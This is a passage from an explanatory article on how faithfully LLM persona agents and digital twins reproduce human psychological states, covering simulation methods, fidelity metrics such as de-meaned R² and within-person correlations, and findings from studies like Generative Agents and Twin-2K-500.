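# How faithfully LLM persona agents reproduce human psychological states

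## Persona agents and the psychological states they are asked to simulate

A persona agent is a large language model that answers questions, talks or acts as a person described to it in text. This description, called the persona, can be as short as a single line giving an age and an occupation, or as long as a real person's full set of answers to earlier surveys. Researchers use persona agents in place of human participants, patients or students. Many of these simulations concern psychological states, such as stress, cheerfulness, anxiety and depression, and how they affect the simulated person's behavior.

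A digital twin is a persona agent built from data about one real, identifiable participant and meant to answer as that participant would. A simulated patient is a persona agent that plays someone with a mental disorder. Researchers can test these systems without settling whether they feel anything, by checking whether their outputs match human data, for example whether simulated students report about as much stress before an exam as real students do. The human data are nearly always self-reports, which are an imperfect record of what people felt.

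### From a persona to an answer

A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". A persona is text placed before the question, and it shifts the probabilities of the answers in the same way.

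A researcher simulating a student before an exam might write, "You are Mara, 20, a second-year chemistry student. You worry easily. Your organic chemistry exam is tomorrow at nine and you slept five hours." The researcher then adds a scene to react to or a questionnaire item, such as "How stressed do you feel right now, from 1 to 5?" The model might assign a probability of 0.6 to the answer 4, 0.3 to 5 and 0.1 to 3 (invented figures). The program draws one answer at random according to those probabilities and records it. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a less likely answer; near zero, the program records 4 almost every time. If the researcher deletes the sentence about the exam, the probabilities will probably change. Researchers would need to test whether they change as much as real students' answers do.

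To simulate a group, researchers repeat this with many personas. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which each call to the model counts as one draw from the answers such a person might give, and the pooled draws represent the population. Small additions to the persona can have large effects. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a simulation of the European Social Survey in which adding just a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from -0.03 to 0.52. Researchers also have to make choices beyond the persona. Besides the amount of demographic detail, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines the choice of model, the temperature and how a multi-item scale is presented to the model.

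The method goes back to Argyle's group, which used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. They used demographic data from real participants in large US surveys to write a short first-person backstory for each one, and ended the text where the answer should come. One backstory described a young, white, upper-class man who was a strong Republican and was about to list four words for supporters of the Democratic Party. GPT-3 continued with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". The group called a set of these simulated respondents a silicon sample.

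The backstories came from real surveys for a statistical reason. If V is how people vote and B is their background, the overall vote depends on how people of each background vote, P(V|B), and how common each background is, P(B). A model trained on internet text has a skewed P(B), because internet users are not a cross-section of the electorate. Backstories from a nationally representative survey correct P(B), so the researcher has to trust the model only for P(V|B).

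Argyle and colleagues first hired 2,873 people to judge lists of four words without knowing who or what had written them. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The group was looking for what they call algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those in human sub-populations. They added that this does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual. The founding evidence was therefore about groups, and about political attitudes, which change much more slowly than moods. Newer models still differ from humans even at the group level. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a fast and a slow way of producing silicon samples (sets of simulated respondents) with OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and both diverged meaningfully from the human reference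 samples.

### Memory, reflection and a simulated day

Mara's answer comes from one call to the model. If you ask her again "tomorrow", the model starts from the same persona and has no record of how the exam went unless someone adds it to the text. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a program that adds this kind of information. They placed 25 characters in Smallville, a simulated town in the style of the video game The Sims, and started each from a one-paragraph description. One of them, Eddy Lin, is a 19-year-old music student with a composition to finish for class.

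The program keeps a log for each character, the memory stream, of everything the character does and observes. The log soon grows too long to fit into a prompt, so before each decision the program scores every entry and passes on only the best:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program rescales each term to run from 0 to 1. It multiplies recency by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the entry, so before rescaling, an entry keeps about 89% of its recency after a day and 43% after a week. The model rates each event's importance from 1 to 10 when the event enters the log; cleaning the room got a 2, and asking one's crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the entry and the present situation. If Mara ran on this program, a failed mock exam would score high on importance, and also on relevance once a friend asked about revision, so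 the program would retrieve it and leave Monday's breakfast in the log.

Two more routines use the log. The first runs when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. The program gives the model the latest 100 entries and prompts it for questions they could answer, then for conclusions. These conclusions, called "reflections," go back into the log as memories. For Mara, one might read "Mara is putting off the topics she finds hardest." In the second routine, planning, the model drafts the day in five to eight blocks, splits them into hours and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes, and may revise the plan when something happens. Without a plan, one character ate lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at one.

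The architecture represents all of this as text, with no separate quantity for stress that rises before an exam and falls afterwards, so Mara's mood lasts only as long as the retrieved entries suggest it. In a person, by contrast, a bad night affects the next day whether or not they think about it.

To test whether the agents were believable, Park's group interviewed them after two game days. Then 100 evaluators each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked answers to the same questions from five sources. The full program came first with a rating of 29.89, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. The version without reflection scored 26.88, and the version without reflection or planning scored 25.64. A version with no access to the log came last, at 21.21.

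The human benchmark scored 22.95, below three of the four programs. Online workers produced its answers by watching the replay and then writing in the character's voice. Park and colleagues meant it as a basic level of competence and say it does not represent the best a human could do. More importantly, the characters were invented, so there was no real Eddy Lin whose answers could have contradicted the agent's. A character can be believable even if it reports twice as much stress as real music students do.

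The agents also tended to be too formal and agreeable. A wife greeted her husband formally and ended by politely thanking him for the talk. Isabella, who was planning a Valentine's Day party, rarely refused a suggestion, even when it didn't suit her, and over time took on other characters' interests. The researchers suspected that this came from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. Such behavior is a minor flaw in a game, but it could ruin the simulation of a patient who ought to be withdrawn or irritable. Park's group has since built agents that simulate real people, based on interviews with about 1,000 of them.

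### What the agents are for

The most modest use of persona agents is piloting. A researcher first runs a planned study on the agents, to find a task that participants will misunderstand or to choose among designs, and then runs the real study on people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish piloting from the bolder practice of checking simulated answers against human ones in one setting and then using them in place of human answers in a related setting. They argue that partial evidence that simulated answers resemble human ones cannot rule out systematic bias when the simulated answers are used this way, and they count believability rankings like Smallville's as partial evidence of this kind.

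Clinical uses rely mostly on simulated patients. Trainee counsellors can practise a difficult first session without putting a patient at risk, and developers of therapy chatbots can run many conversations with simulated patients before a person in distress uses the product. Researchers also test interventions, for instance by giving half of a group of simulated students a message about coping with exams and comparing the two halves' reported stress.

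These uses need different things from the agent. A pilot study can succeed if the agents merely have trouble with the same badly worded questions that people would. But a counsellor who has practised only on simulated patients who open up at the first kind word will have a false idea of how real patients behave.

### States, traits and the questionnaires

Mara's stress on the evening before the exam is a state, which changes from day to day or hour to hour, while her tendency to worry is a trait, which persists from one exam to the next. The usual inventory of traits is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency towards negative emotion). A persona often specifies the traits but not the state, which the model has to produce.

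The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) uses the same words to measure momentary states and lasting traits. Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988) presented it in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, with ten words for positive affect, such as "enthusiastic" and "alert", and ten for negative affect, such as "nervous" and "upset". Respondents rate each word from 1 to 5 for how they feel "right now" or "in general", depending on the instructions. When 101 students completed both versions twice, eight weeks apart, their "right now" ratings correlated at .54 for positive and .45 for negative affect. Their "in general" ratings correlated at .68 and .71, which the researchers considered high enough for trait measures. Even the momentary ratings showed some stability, since a passing mood partly reflects a person's usual level. Trait positive affect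 corresponds roughly to extraversion, and trait negative affect to neuroticism.

The students' scores are a useful reference for reading simulated data. Their negative affect "right now" averaged 14.8, with a standard deviation of 5.4, on a scale whose lowest possible total is 10. A simulated student who answered "moderately" to every negative word would score 30, almost three standard deviations above the students' average, even though the answers would not look odd. Positive and negative affect correlated only weakly, between -.12 and -.23, so an agent whose good mood always fell exactly as its bad mood rose would be unlike the people in this sample.

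Psychological states need to be measured repeatedly. In ecological momentary assessment (EMA), people report what they are feeling or doing several times over days or weeks, in their ordinary surroundings and now usually by phone. According to the review *Ecological momentary assessment* (2008), the method reduces recall errors and shows how behaviour changes over time and across situations.

Clinical questionnaires cover a longer period. On the PHQ-9, for depression, and the GAD-7, for generalised anxiety, respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the last two weeks. The options are "not at all" (0), "several days" (1), "more than half the days" (2) and "nearly every day" (3).

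| Questionnaire | Items | Total | How to read the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 9 | 0–27 | 0–4 minimal, 5–9 mild, 10–14 moderate, 15–19 moderately severe, 20–27 severe |
| PHQ-8 | 8 | 0–24 | 10 or more: current depression |
| GAD-7 | 7 | 0–21 | from 5 mild, from 10 moderate, from 15 severe |

The total scores indicate severity but are weaker as diagnoses. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, compared the scores of 580 patients with interviews by mental health professionals. Of the patients with major depression, 88% scored 10 or more, as did 12% of the others. But only 7% of the patients had major depression, so even among those who scored 15 or more, barely half had it.

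The PHQ-8 omits the PHQ-9's ninth item, on thoughts of death and self-harm. According to *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9*, researchers increasingly prefer the PHQ-8 because most positive answers to the ninth item are not associated with suicidality. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) reports that 8.6% of 198,678 US adults surveyed by telephone scored 10 or more.

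Anxiety and depression often occur together. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006), in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, found a correlation of 0.75 between the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8. But 99 of the 169 patients with severe anxiety scores did not have severe depression scores. A simulation that always raised both scores together would fail to reproduce these patients.

### What a self-report records

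Suppose Mara rates her stress as 4 out of 5. Even in real people, such a rating is a poor guide to behaviour, such as whether they revise until two, cancel dinner or snap at a flatmate. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* used a task in which participants must halt a response they are about to make, and found that performance was largely independent of their self-descriptions in questionnaires. One likely reason, which *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* also cites, is that questionnaires cover how someone usually behaves, while a task captures one occasion. Similarly, *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response* found no correlation between the fear people reported at virtual heights and their physiological responses. Showing that an agent reproduces questionnaire answers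 therefore does not show that it reproduces behaviour, which must be tested against human behavioural data.

Errors in self-reports also depend on when people are asked. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* notes that people looking back overestimate both their positive and their negative feelings compared with what they reported at the time. Asking in the moment avoids that error but can introduce another. According to the review *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, first reports of negative states are often higher than later ones for no apparent reason, though some evidence contradicts this. Real students in a two-week phone study might therefore appear to become less stressed when only their way of answering has changed. A simulated student whose stress stayed level would then fail to match the data, but might be closer to what the students felt.

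## How fidelity to real people is measured

A simulation can match human self-reports in one respect and miss them in another. A university estimating its students' average stress before exams needs an accurate mean, but a counsellor who wants to know how a particular student will take a bad result needs an agent that answers as that student would, which is much harder. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, distinguish three levels of fidelity for questionnaire answers: item means, distributions and individuals. Research on psychological states needs further levels, because states change from day to day, vary with factors such as sleep and respond to interventions.

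| Level | What should match | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
| Item means | The average answer to each question | Gap between the averages; mean absolute error |
| Distributions | The spread and shape of the answers to a question | Simulated standard deviation divided by the human one |
| Individuals | Who answers above or below the average, and by how much | Per-item correlation; de-meaned R² |
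| Change within a person | A person's ups and downs around their own average | Within-person correlation; ratio of within-person standard deviations |
| Relations between variables | How strongly two variables go together | Simulated correlation against the human one |
| Effects of an intervention | The difference between treated and untreated groups | Effect size in standard deviations |

### Averages, spread and individuals

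An agent can have a larger average error than another and still better capture how people differ. Suppose four students rate their stress from 0 to 100 and answer 20, 35, 45 and 60. One agent answers 40, the item mean, for every student. Its errors are 20, 5, 5 and 20 points, which gives a mean absolute error of 12.5. A second agent answers 35, 50, 60 and 75, which is 15 points too high every time, so its mean absolute error is worse, at 15. But its answers correlate perfectly with the students' (r = 1), and a researcher who noticed the constant error could subtract 15 to get four exact predictions. The first agent's answers can't be corrected this way because they contain no information about any particular student.

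A third agent answers 35, 60, 20 and 45, which are the students' own ratings assigned to the wrong students. The mean is still 40 and the standard deviation is exactly right, but the correlation is 0 and the mean absolute error is 20, the highest of the three. If an agent's answers don't track the differences between people, varying them as much as real answers increases the mean absolute error. Selecting agents by this measure therefore tends to favour those whose answers cluster around the middle.

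Reassigning answers like this also works as a test on real data. The researcher leaves the human answers in place, gives each person's prediction to someone else and recomputes the scores. Item means and spread stay the same, but individual fidelity should drop sharply. If it doesn't, the original score did not depend on whose persona the model received. Ahn and colleagues did this 10,000 times with one set of digital twins, and the twins' de-meaned R² (explained below) fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%, so the twins' answers carried a little information about the people they copied.

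The example uses per-item correlations, which compare people on one question. Many studies instead correlate one person's answers with the agent's across questions, which produces a profile correlation. This can be high even for an agent with no information about the person, because nearly everyone agrees with some of the same statements more than others. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a wide gap between the two kinds of correlation. They tested six models on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions. The digital twins' accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, and their profile correlations were medium to large. But most per-item correlations were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were within the range of a random baseline.

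Zhang and Ma also tried to correct simulated answers to a personality questionnaire after they were generated. Forcing the answers to match the human distribution lowered the per-item correlations. Correcting the average answer to each question removed almost all of the difference in mean trait scores but hardly changed the per-item correlations.

To score many questions together, Ahn and colleagues use de-meaned R². They subtract the human item mean from both the human answer and the prediction, pool all pairs of persons and questions, and square the correlation between the two sets of deviations:

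de-meaned R² = [correlation of (human answer − human item mean) with (prediction − human item mean)]²

An agent that predicts the item mean for everyone gets no credit, because its deviations are all zero. The score is also stricter than per-item correlations. Suppose the students give the same four answers to the stress question and to another question, and the second agent is 15 points too high on the stress question and 15 points too low on the other. Its correlation is 1 on both questions, but its de-meaned R² across them is 0.49, because the errors in level lower the score.

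### Floors and ceilings

A persona agent's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how well a trivial method would do and how well a perfect one could. The natural minimum is the item-mean baseline, which predicts each person's answer with the average answer of the other participants. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an accuracy of 72% for the original Twin-2K-500 twins, which is 88% of the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own earlier answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the calculation, the twins reached 89.0% of the participants' own accuracy, below the item-mean baseline's 92.6%.

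Researchers can also use a more demanding baseline. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, asked 37 language models to answer 68 questions about work as particular Lithuanian employees, whose real answers they had. They combined six aspects of fidelity, including distributions and correlations, into one score. The best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations among answers, scored 0.82, although the researchers had fitted it only to other respondents. The employees' real answers scored 0.89, so the copula came within 0.07 of them, and no language model scored higher than the copula.

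That 0.89 is one kind of ceiling. For individual answers, the ceiling usually comes from asking people the same question twice, because people don't always give the same answer. In Twin-2K-500, participants twice answered 49 of the questions that Ahn's team analysed, typically about four weeks apart. After the researchers removed the item means, the two sets of answers correlated at .612.

If each deviation from the item mean consists of a stable part and random noise, this correlation equals the stable part's share of the variance. The highest possible de-meaned R² is therefore 61.2%, which a predictor would reach only by getting every stable part exactly right. A person's own earlier answer would explain less, about 37% (.612 squared), because it contains noise of its own, so a simulation could predict a person's answers better than their own earlier answers do.

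The ceiling is harder to set for states. If Mara rates her stress the evening before an exam and gives a lower rating four weeks later, the drop is real, but this calculation would treat it as noise. Changes like this probably help explain why the students' "right now" PANAS ratings were less stable than their "in general" ratings. An agent given only Mara's traits cannot predict such a drop, but one whose persona mentions the exam might. A fair ceiling for daily stress would need a second rating within minutes or hours of the first.

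### What published studies have tested

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers that propose, use or test language models as substitutes for human respondents. They recorded the highest level of fidelity tested in each of the 52 empirical papers that broadly favour the practice.

| Highest level tested | Papers |
|---|---|
| Item means or other group averages | 35 |
| Distributions | 11 |
| Individuals, across several questions each | 6 |

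None of the six papers in the last row compared its agents with the item-mean baseline. One excluded such baselines on purpose because computing them requires the human answers that the agents are supposed to predict. The objection is reasonable if the baseline is meant as another way to predict answers to a new survey. It is weaker for testing whether the agents' answers depend on the person, since a validation study already has the human answers.

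The counts cover what the papers tested, including some tests on which models did badly. In one of the 11 papers that examined distributions, the middle half of a model's answers to each of several estimation questions were identical, while the middle half of people's answers varied by hundreds. The coding was also strict, so a study that predicted a single answer per person counted as a test of averages even if it tailored the prediction to that person. The team did not code the 16 critical papers in the pool by level, and it added some papers because they were directly relevant, so the proportions are not estimates for the whole field. Even so, readers should probably assume that a claim that agents "match human responses" refers to averages unless the paper shows otherwise.

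### Change within a person

All of these measures can be computed from answers given on one day. Suppose the student who averages 20 on the stress scale reports 10, 20 and 30 on three successive days, and the agent reports 30, 20 and 10. The agent has the right average and the right amount of variation but gets the direction of every change wrong.

Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, assembled measures for data of this kind and applied them to simulated employees over six workdays. They first split the total variance into differences between people's averages and changes within each person. If every simulated student had a realistic level of stress that never changed, the data would look realistic on any single day, but the split would show no within-person variance. To compare the size of the daily changes, they divided the simulated within-person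 standard deviation by the human one and took the absolute value of the natural logarithm. An exact match scores 0, and simulated students score 0.69 if they vary either half as much or twice as much as real ones.

The within-person correlation measures whether two variables rise and fall together in the same person. For each person, the researcher subtracts that person's own average from both variables and then correlates what is left. The result can have the opposite sign to the correlation between people. For example, students who revise a lot may be less stressed on average than those who revise little, even though each student is more stressed on the days of heaviest revision, because those come just before exams. An agent that has learned to associate preparation with calm could reproduce the first pattern and reverse the second. Most of the models Vaid and Whillans tested recovered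 the direction of established relations between variables but not the within-person correlations.

Researchers use an equivalence test to decide whether a simulated value is close enough to the human one. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because a small study can miss a real difference. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be unimportant, say 5 points on a stress scale. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The simulation passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5. If the interval runs from −4 to 10, the difference is not significant, but the simulation does not pass. If it runs from 1 to 4, the simulation passes even though its value is detectably too high. Because the result depends on the margin, the researcher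 should set it before seeing the data.

### Relations between variables and effects of interventions

A simulation may reproduce the distributions of stress and sleep and still get the relation between them wrong. Language models often make such relations more regular than they are in people. In the Lithuanian data, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined mediation, where one variable affects another through a third. For example, employees who welcome change might be more engaged and perform better as a result. The simulated data produced statistically significant indirect effects on four of seven paths for which the human data showed none. The researchers also trained a regression on simulated respondents and used it to predict real ones. On average, it did worse than predicting the mean for everyone (R² of −0.14, against 0.28 for a regression trained on people).

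Persona agents can reproduce the average effect of an intervention without capturing how individual participants differ. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, compared human participants with their digital twins in 12 classic experiments from Twin-2K-500. One was a framing task, which tests whether people choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses. The framing shifted the human answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. But after the researchers subtracted each condition's average, the correlation between the participants' answers and their twins' was 0.003, so the twins' answers gave almost no indication of who would be unusually high or low within a condition.

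The twins' highest correlation in any experiment, 0.260, came in a task where they got the direction of the effect wrong. The task tested proportion dominance, the tendency to give more weight to proportions than to absolute numbers. The effect was 0.22 in people and −0.04 in the twins. A researcher testing a message about exam stress needs the effect to be right, and also needs a high correlation if they want to know which students the message will help.

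### How much the set-up matters

All these scores depend on how the researcher sets up the simulation. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, using nine models and a range of settings and prompts. The people had completed two scales, which measured their belief that people get what they deserve and their gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans.

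The two scales correlated at .26 in the human data and at between −.40 and .78 in the simulated data. The most accurate set-up, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave .24, but raising the temperature to 1.5 changed that to −.18. Simulated and real scores never correlated above .40 on either scale. No set-up did well on every measure, and those that ranked people better on the first scale tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the scales.

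Part of this spread reflects the small human sample. Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two halves and found that the correlations in the two halves differed by a median of .24. The simulated correlations differed from the human correlation by a median of .26, so a typical silicon sample was about as accurate as another few dozen people. However, the set-ups that most often beat the human halves had little or no demographic information, so it is hard to attribute this accuracy to the personas.

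Choosing a set-up by its score is the more serious problem. Cummins picked the set-up that did best on half of the people, where it produced a correlation of .169, close to the human value of .165. On the other half, it produced −.02, while the human value was .357. A second study used 500 respondents and the survey task on which Argyle's group had reported close agreement between GPT-3 and human data. Across the 53 set-ups that yielded enough usable answers, the match with the human pattern of associations ranged from .23 to .84. The set-up that did best on the first half of the data still matched fairly well on the second, falling from .877 to .804.

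Cummins recommends that researchers state in advance which feature they want to reproduce, report results across all plausible set-ups, and use one part of the human data to choose a set-up and the rest to test it. The first study suggests that the last step helps little with a few dozen people.

### What plausibility ratings can show

In many evaluations, laypeople, clinicians or other language models rate whether an answer or a conversation seems realistic. These ratings can expose gross failures. For example, an experienced clinician will notice, perhaps without needing a questionnaire score, if a simulated patient with severe depression chats happily about holiday plans.

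A high rating from a judge is much weaker evidence. Stress ratings of 20, 40 and 60 are all plausible for almost any student, so a judge who saw the answers one at a time would pass all three agents in the worked example. The judge would have to see many answers together to notice that the first agent never varies, and would need the students' real ratings to notice that the third had mixed up the students.

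Judges also rely on their own expectations, which can be wrong in the same way as the simulation. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which language models wrote as members of particular demographic groups. The results were often closer to what outsiders expected the group to say than to what its members said. An outsider judging those answers might well find them convincing. A language model judge has probably learned its expectations from much the same kind of text as the agent, so its approval adds little independent evidence.

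A full questionnaire can reveal patterns that a single answer does not. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a simple classifier to separate real from simulated respondents. Given one of each, it would correctly pick out the real one 99% of the time for the typical language model.

Some researchers also ask the agent to explain its answer and treat a sensible explanation as evidence of fidelity. Hullman and colleagues caution against this because models' explanations can leave out parts of the prompt that demonstrably changed the answer.

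### From validation to use

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies for drawing conclusions about people from such checks. In the first, validate-then-simulate, the researcher shows that agents match people in one setting and then uses agents without human participants in a related one. This strategy rests on two assumptions that are hard to defend, one of which is that the model did not see the test material during training. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish their training data, and a review of 53 studies found only one that had compared models with people on new scenarios.

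The other assumption is that the agents' errors are unrelated to what the researcher is studying. If an agent overstates women's stress by 5 points and understates men's by 5, the average in a balanced sample is exactly right, but the gap between women and men is off by 10 points. High accuracy does not prevent such errors. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet a regression on its labels was off by roughly 30%, and the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

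Piloting, or simulate-then-validate, is less risky because a misleading simulation leads to a wasted study or a missed idea, not a published finding. It may still save less than hoped. In a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If most of the interventions on a list do nothing, agents like these will make many of them look effective. Any validation of agents for piloting should therefore include interventions known to have failed.

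Statistical calibration keeps some human participants in the study itself. The best-known version, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as follows:

estimate = human average − λ × (agents' average for the surveyed people − agents' average for everyone else)

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1, which the method sets according to how useful the predictions are. The second agent in the worked example is always 15 points too high, so its average for the four surveyed students is 55, while their actual average is 40. If its average for 1,000 other students is 58 and λ is 1, the estimate is 40 − (55 − 58) = 43. The constant error cancels out, leaving the information that the four students were a little less stressed than the rest. (Four people would be far too few in practice.) With the agent that always answers 40, the term in brackets is zero and the estimate is the human average,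 so that agent doesn't help, even though its mean absolute error is smaller.

Calibration protects the estimate from the agents' bias if the people surveyed come from the same population as those who weren't, and if there are enough of them to measure that bias. The gains so far have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that in a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions. In two social surveys with 100 human answers each, the gain was equivalent to at most 14 more human answers.

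Individual fidelity limits how much simulated answers can improve the precision of an estimate. Even an unlimited supply of them can reduce the estimate's variance only by a fraction no larger than the square of the correlation between predicted and real answers. Wang and colleagues calculate that replacing a tenth of the participants in an experiment without losing precision requires that square to exceed 0.10, which means a correlation above about 0.32 within conditions. The median correlation in their 12 experiments was 0.028, and even the twins in the proportion dominance task, at 0.260, fell short.

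## Digital twins compared with the people they copy

In the most direct test of a digital twin, researchers put the same questions to the twin and to the person who supplied its persona, then compare the answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind with 1,052 US adults. An automated voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story and views on society. Participants also completed the General Social Survey (GSS), which covers Americans' attitudes and backgrounds, and a Big Five questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. They took these measures again two weeks later. According to Ahn and colleagues, the first version of the study reported that the agents reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves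 did at the retest.

### What the 85% hides

As with the 88% for the Twin-2K-500 twins, a method that uses no information about the individual can score well on this ratio. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, and their new figures make it possible to calculate the ratio for such a method.

| Source of the predicted answer | GSS answers correct | Share of retest accuracy |
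|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Agent with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer is 59.3% accurate, which is 75% of the participants' own accuracy of 79.5%. An agent can gain the remaining 20.2 percentage points by knowing the person. Agents given demographics gained about a twentieth of that, agents given the interview gained half, and agents given both the interview and survey answers gained two thirds.

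Half the distance is still a real gain, and a second check supports this. For 200 participants, Park's team also ran a generic agent with no information about the person. The demographic agents matched the generic agent's answers 75% of the time and their own person's answers 61% of the time. Agents given interviews and survey answers matched the generic agent 64% of the time and their own person 73% of the time.

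Much of the gain seems to come from facts in the interviews that bear on the question. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten GSS questions, and information from which the model could infer the answers to about four in ten. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Interview length mattered less, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript.

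Big Five scores from agents given demographics correlated with the participants' scores at .73, and those from agents given the richest persona correlated at .86. The participants' own scores correlated at .95 when they retook the test. These correlations probably compare the five traits within each person, because the demographic agents' average error (0.65 on a five-point scale) was no smaller than the error from predicting the sample mean for everyone. The richest persona reduced the agents' average error to 0.47, about halfway to the participants' retest error of 0.30.

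Richer personas improved predictions of how participants described themselves, but not of their choices in economic games, where they decided how much to share or whether to trust someone. The average error in the games was 0.27 of the scale with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Always predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28.

Across the whole sample, Park and colleagues found that the agents' answers varied less than people's. The demographic agents had 70% of the human spread, and the agents with interviews and surveys had 87%. The agents' answers to different questions were also more strongly correlated than people's. The average correlation between two GSS questions, ignoring its sign, was .12 in people, .36 in the demographic agents and .21 in those with interviews and surveys. In five replicated experiments, the agents exaggerated the effects by a median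 factor of 8.2 with demographics and 4.9 with the richest persona.

### New questions for an old panel

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,784 returning participants of Twin-2K-500 with their digital twins across 19 new studies. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with a persona containing one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, which had taken that person almost two and a half hours to complete. More than half of these were personality questions, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, pricing and classic experiments on judgement. In the new studies, the people and their twins answered the same questions, which produced 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job.

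The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale, so an average error of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 gives 0.833. They computed correlations across people, separately for each outcome.

| Persona | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | .197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | .145 |
| Empty | 0.734 | .080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | .001 |

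Twins given the 500 answers were 0.002 more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, a difference that was not statistically significant. The correlation improved more, but at .197 it was still low. The empty persona's correlation is above zero because participants saw different versions of some questions. Peng and colleagues point out that the much higher correlations in Park's 2024 version were profile correlations, computed across each person's questions.

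The twins' group averages were not very precise either. They differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations, roughly the error a researcher would make by surveying about ten people.

To test whether the records or the language model limited the twins' accuracy, Peng's team trained a conventional machine-learning program, XGBoost, on the same records plus other participants' answers to each new question. Even with 650 participants, its correlation stayed below .29. The twins, which had no such answers, matched XGBoost trained on about 180 participants. By this measure, the language model made fairly good use of records that contain only limited information about how someone will answer a new question.

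### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins misrepresented their originals, the first of which they call insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was also closer to the empty persona's (a gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to its own person's (0.252). This second finding is weaker evidence against the twins than it seems, because a person's answer depends partly on chance and on details that no persona records. Even an ideal predictor with limited information would usually give answers closer to the typical answer than to the person's.

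The same caution applies to stereotyping, the second distortion. Fully informed twins differed from demographics-only twins by just 0.132, which suggests that the model relied heavily on traits such as age, sex and politics. In a study of fees and surcharges, for example, the twins of liberal participants supported regulation more strongly than the participants did.

Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some groups, here people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Part of such a gap may arise because some groups answer less consistently themselves. In Park's data, accuracy with the most detailed persona differed by 2.7 percentage points between education groups and 2.6 points between income groups, while the participants' own consistency differed by 3.5 and 3.9 points.

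The fourth distortion is ideological. Twins described others as fairer and more trustworthy than people did, and their answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. They also tended to give the more socially desirable answer, and their answers correlated less with people's on questions where social desirability mattered. This could matter for psychological symptoms, which many people are reluctant to admit.

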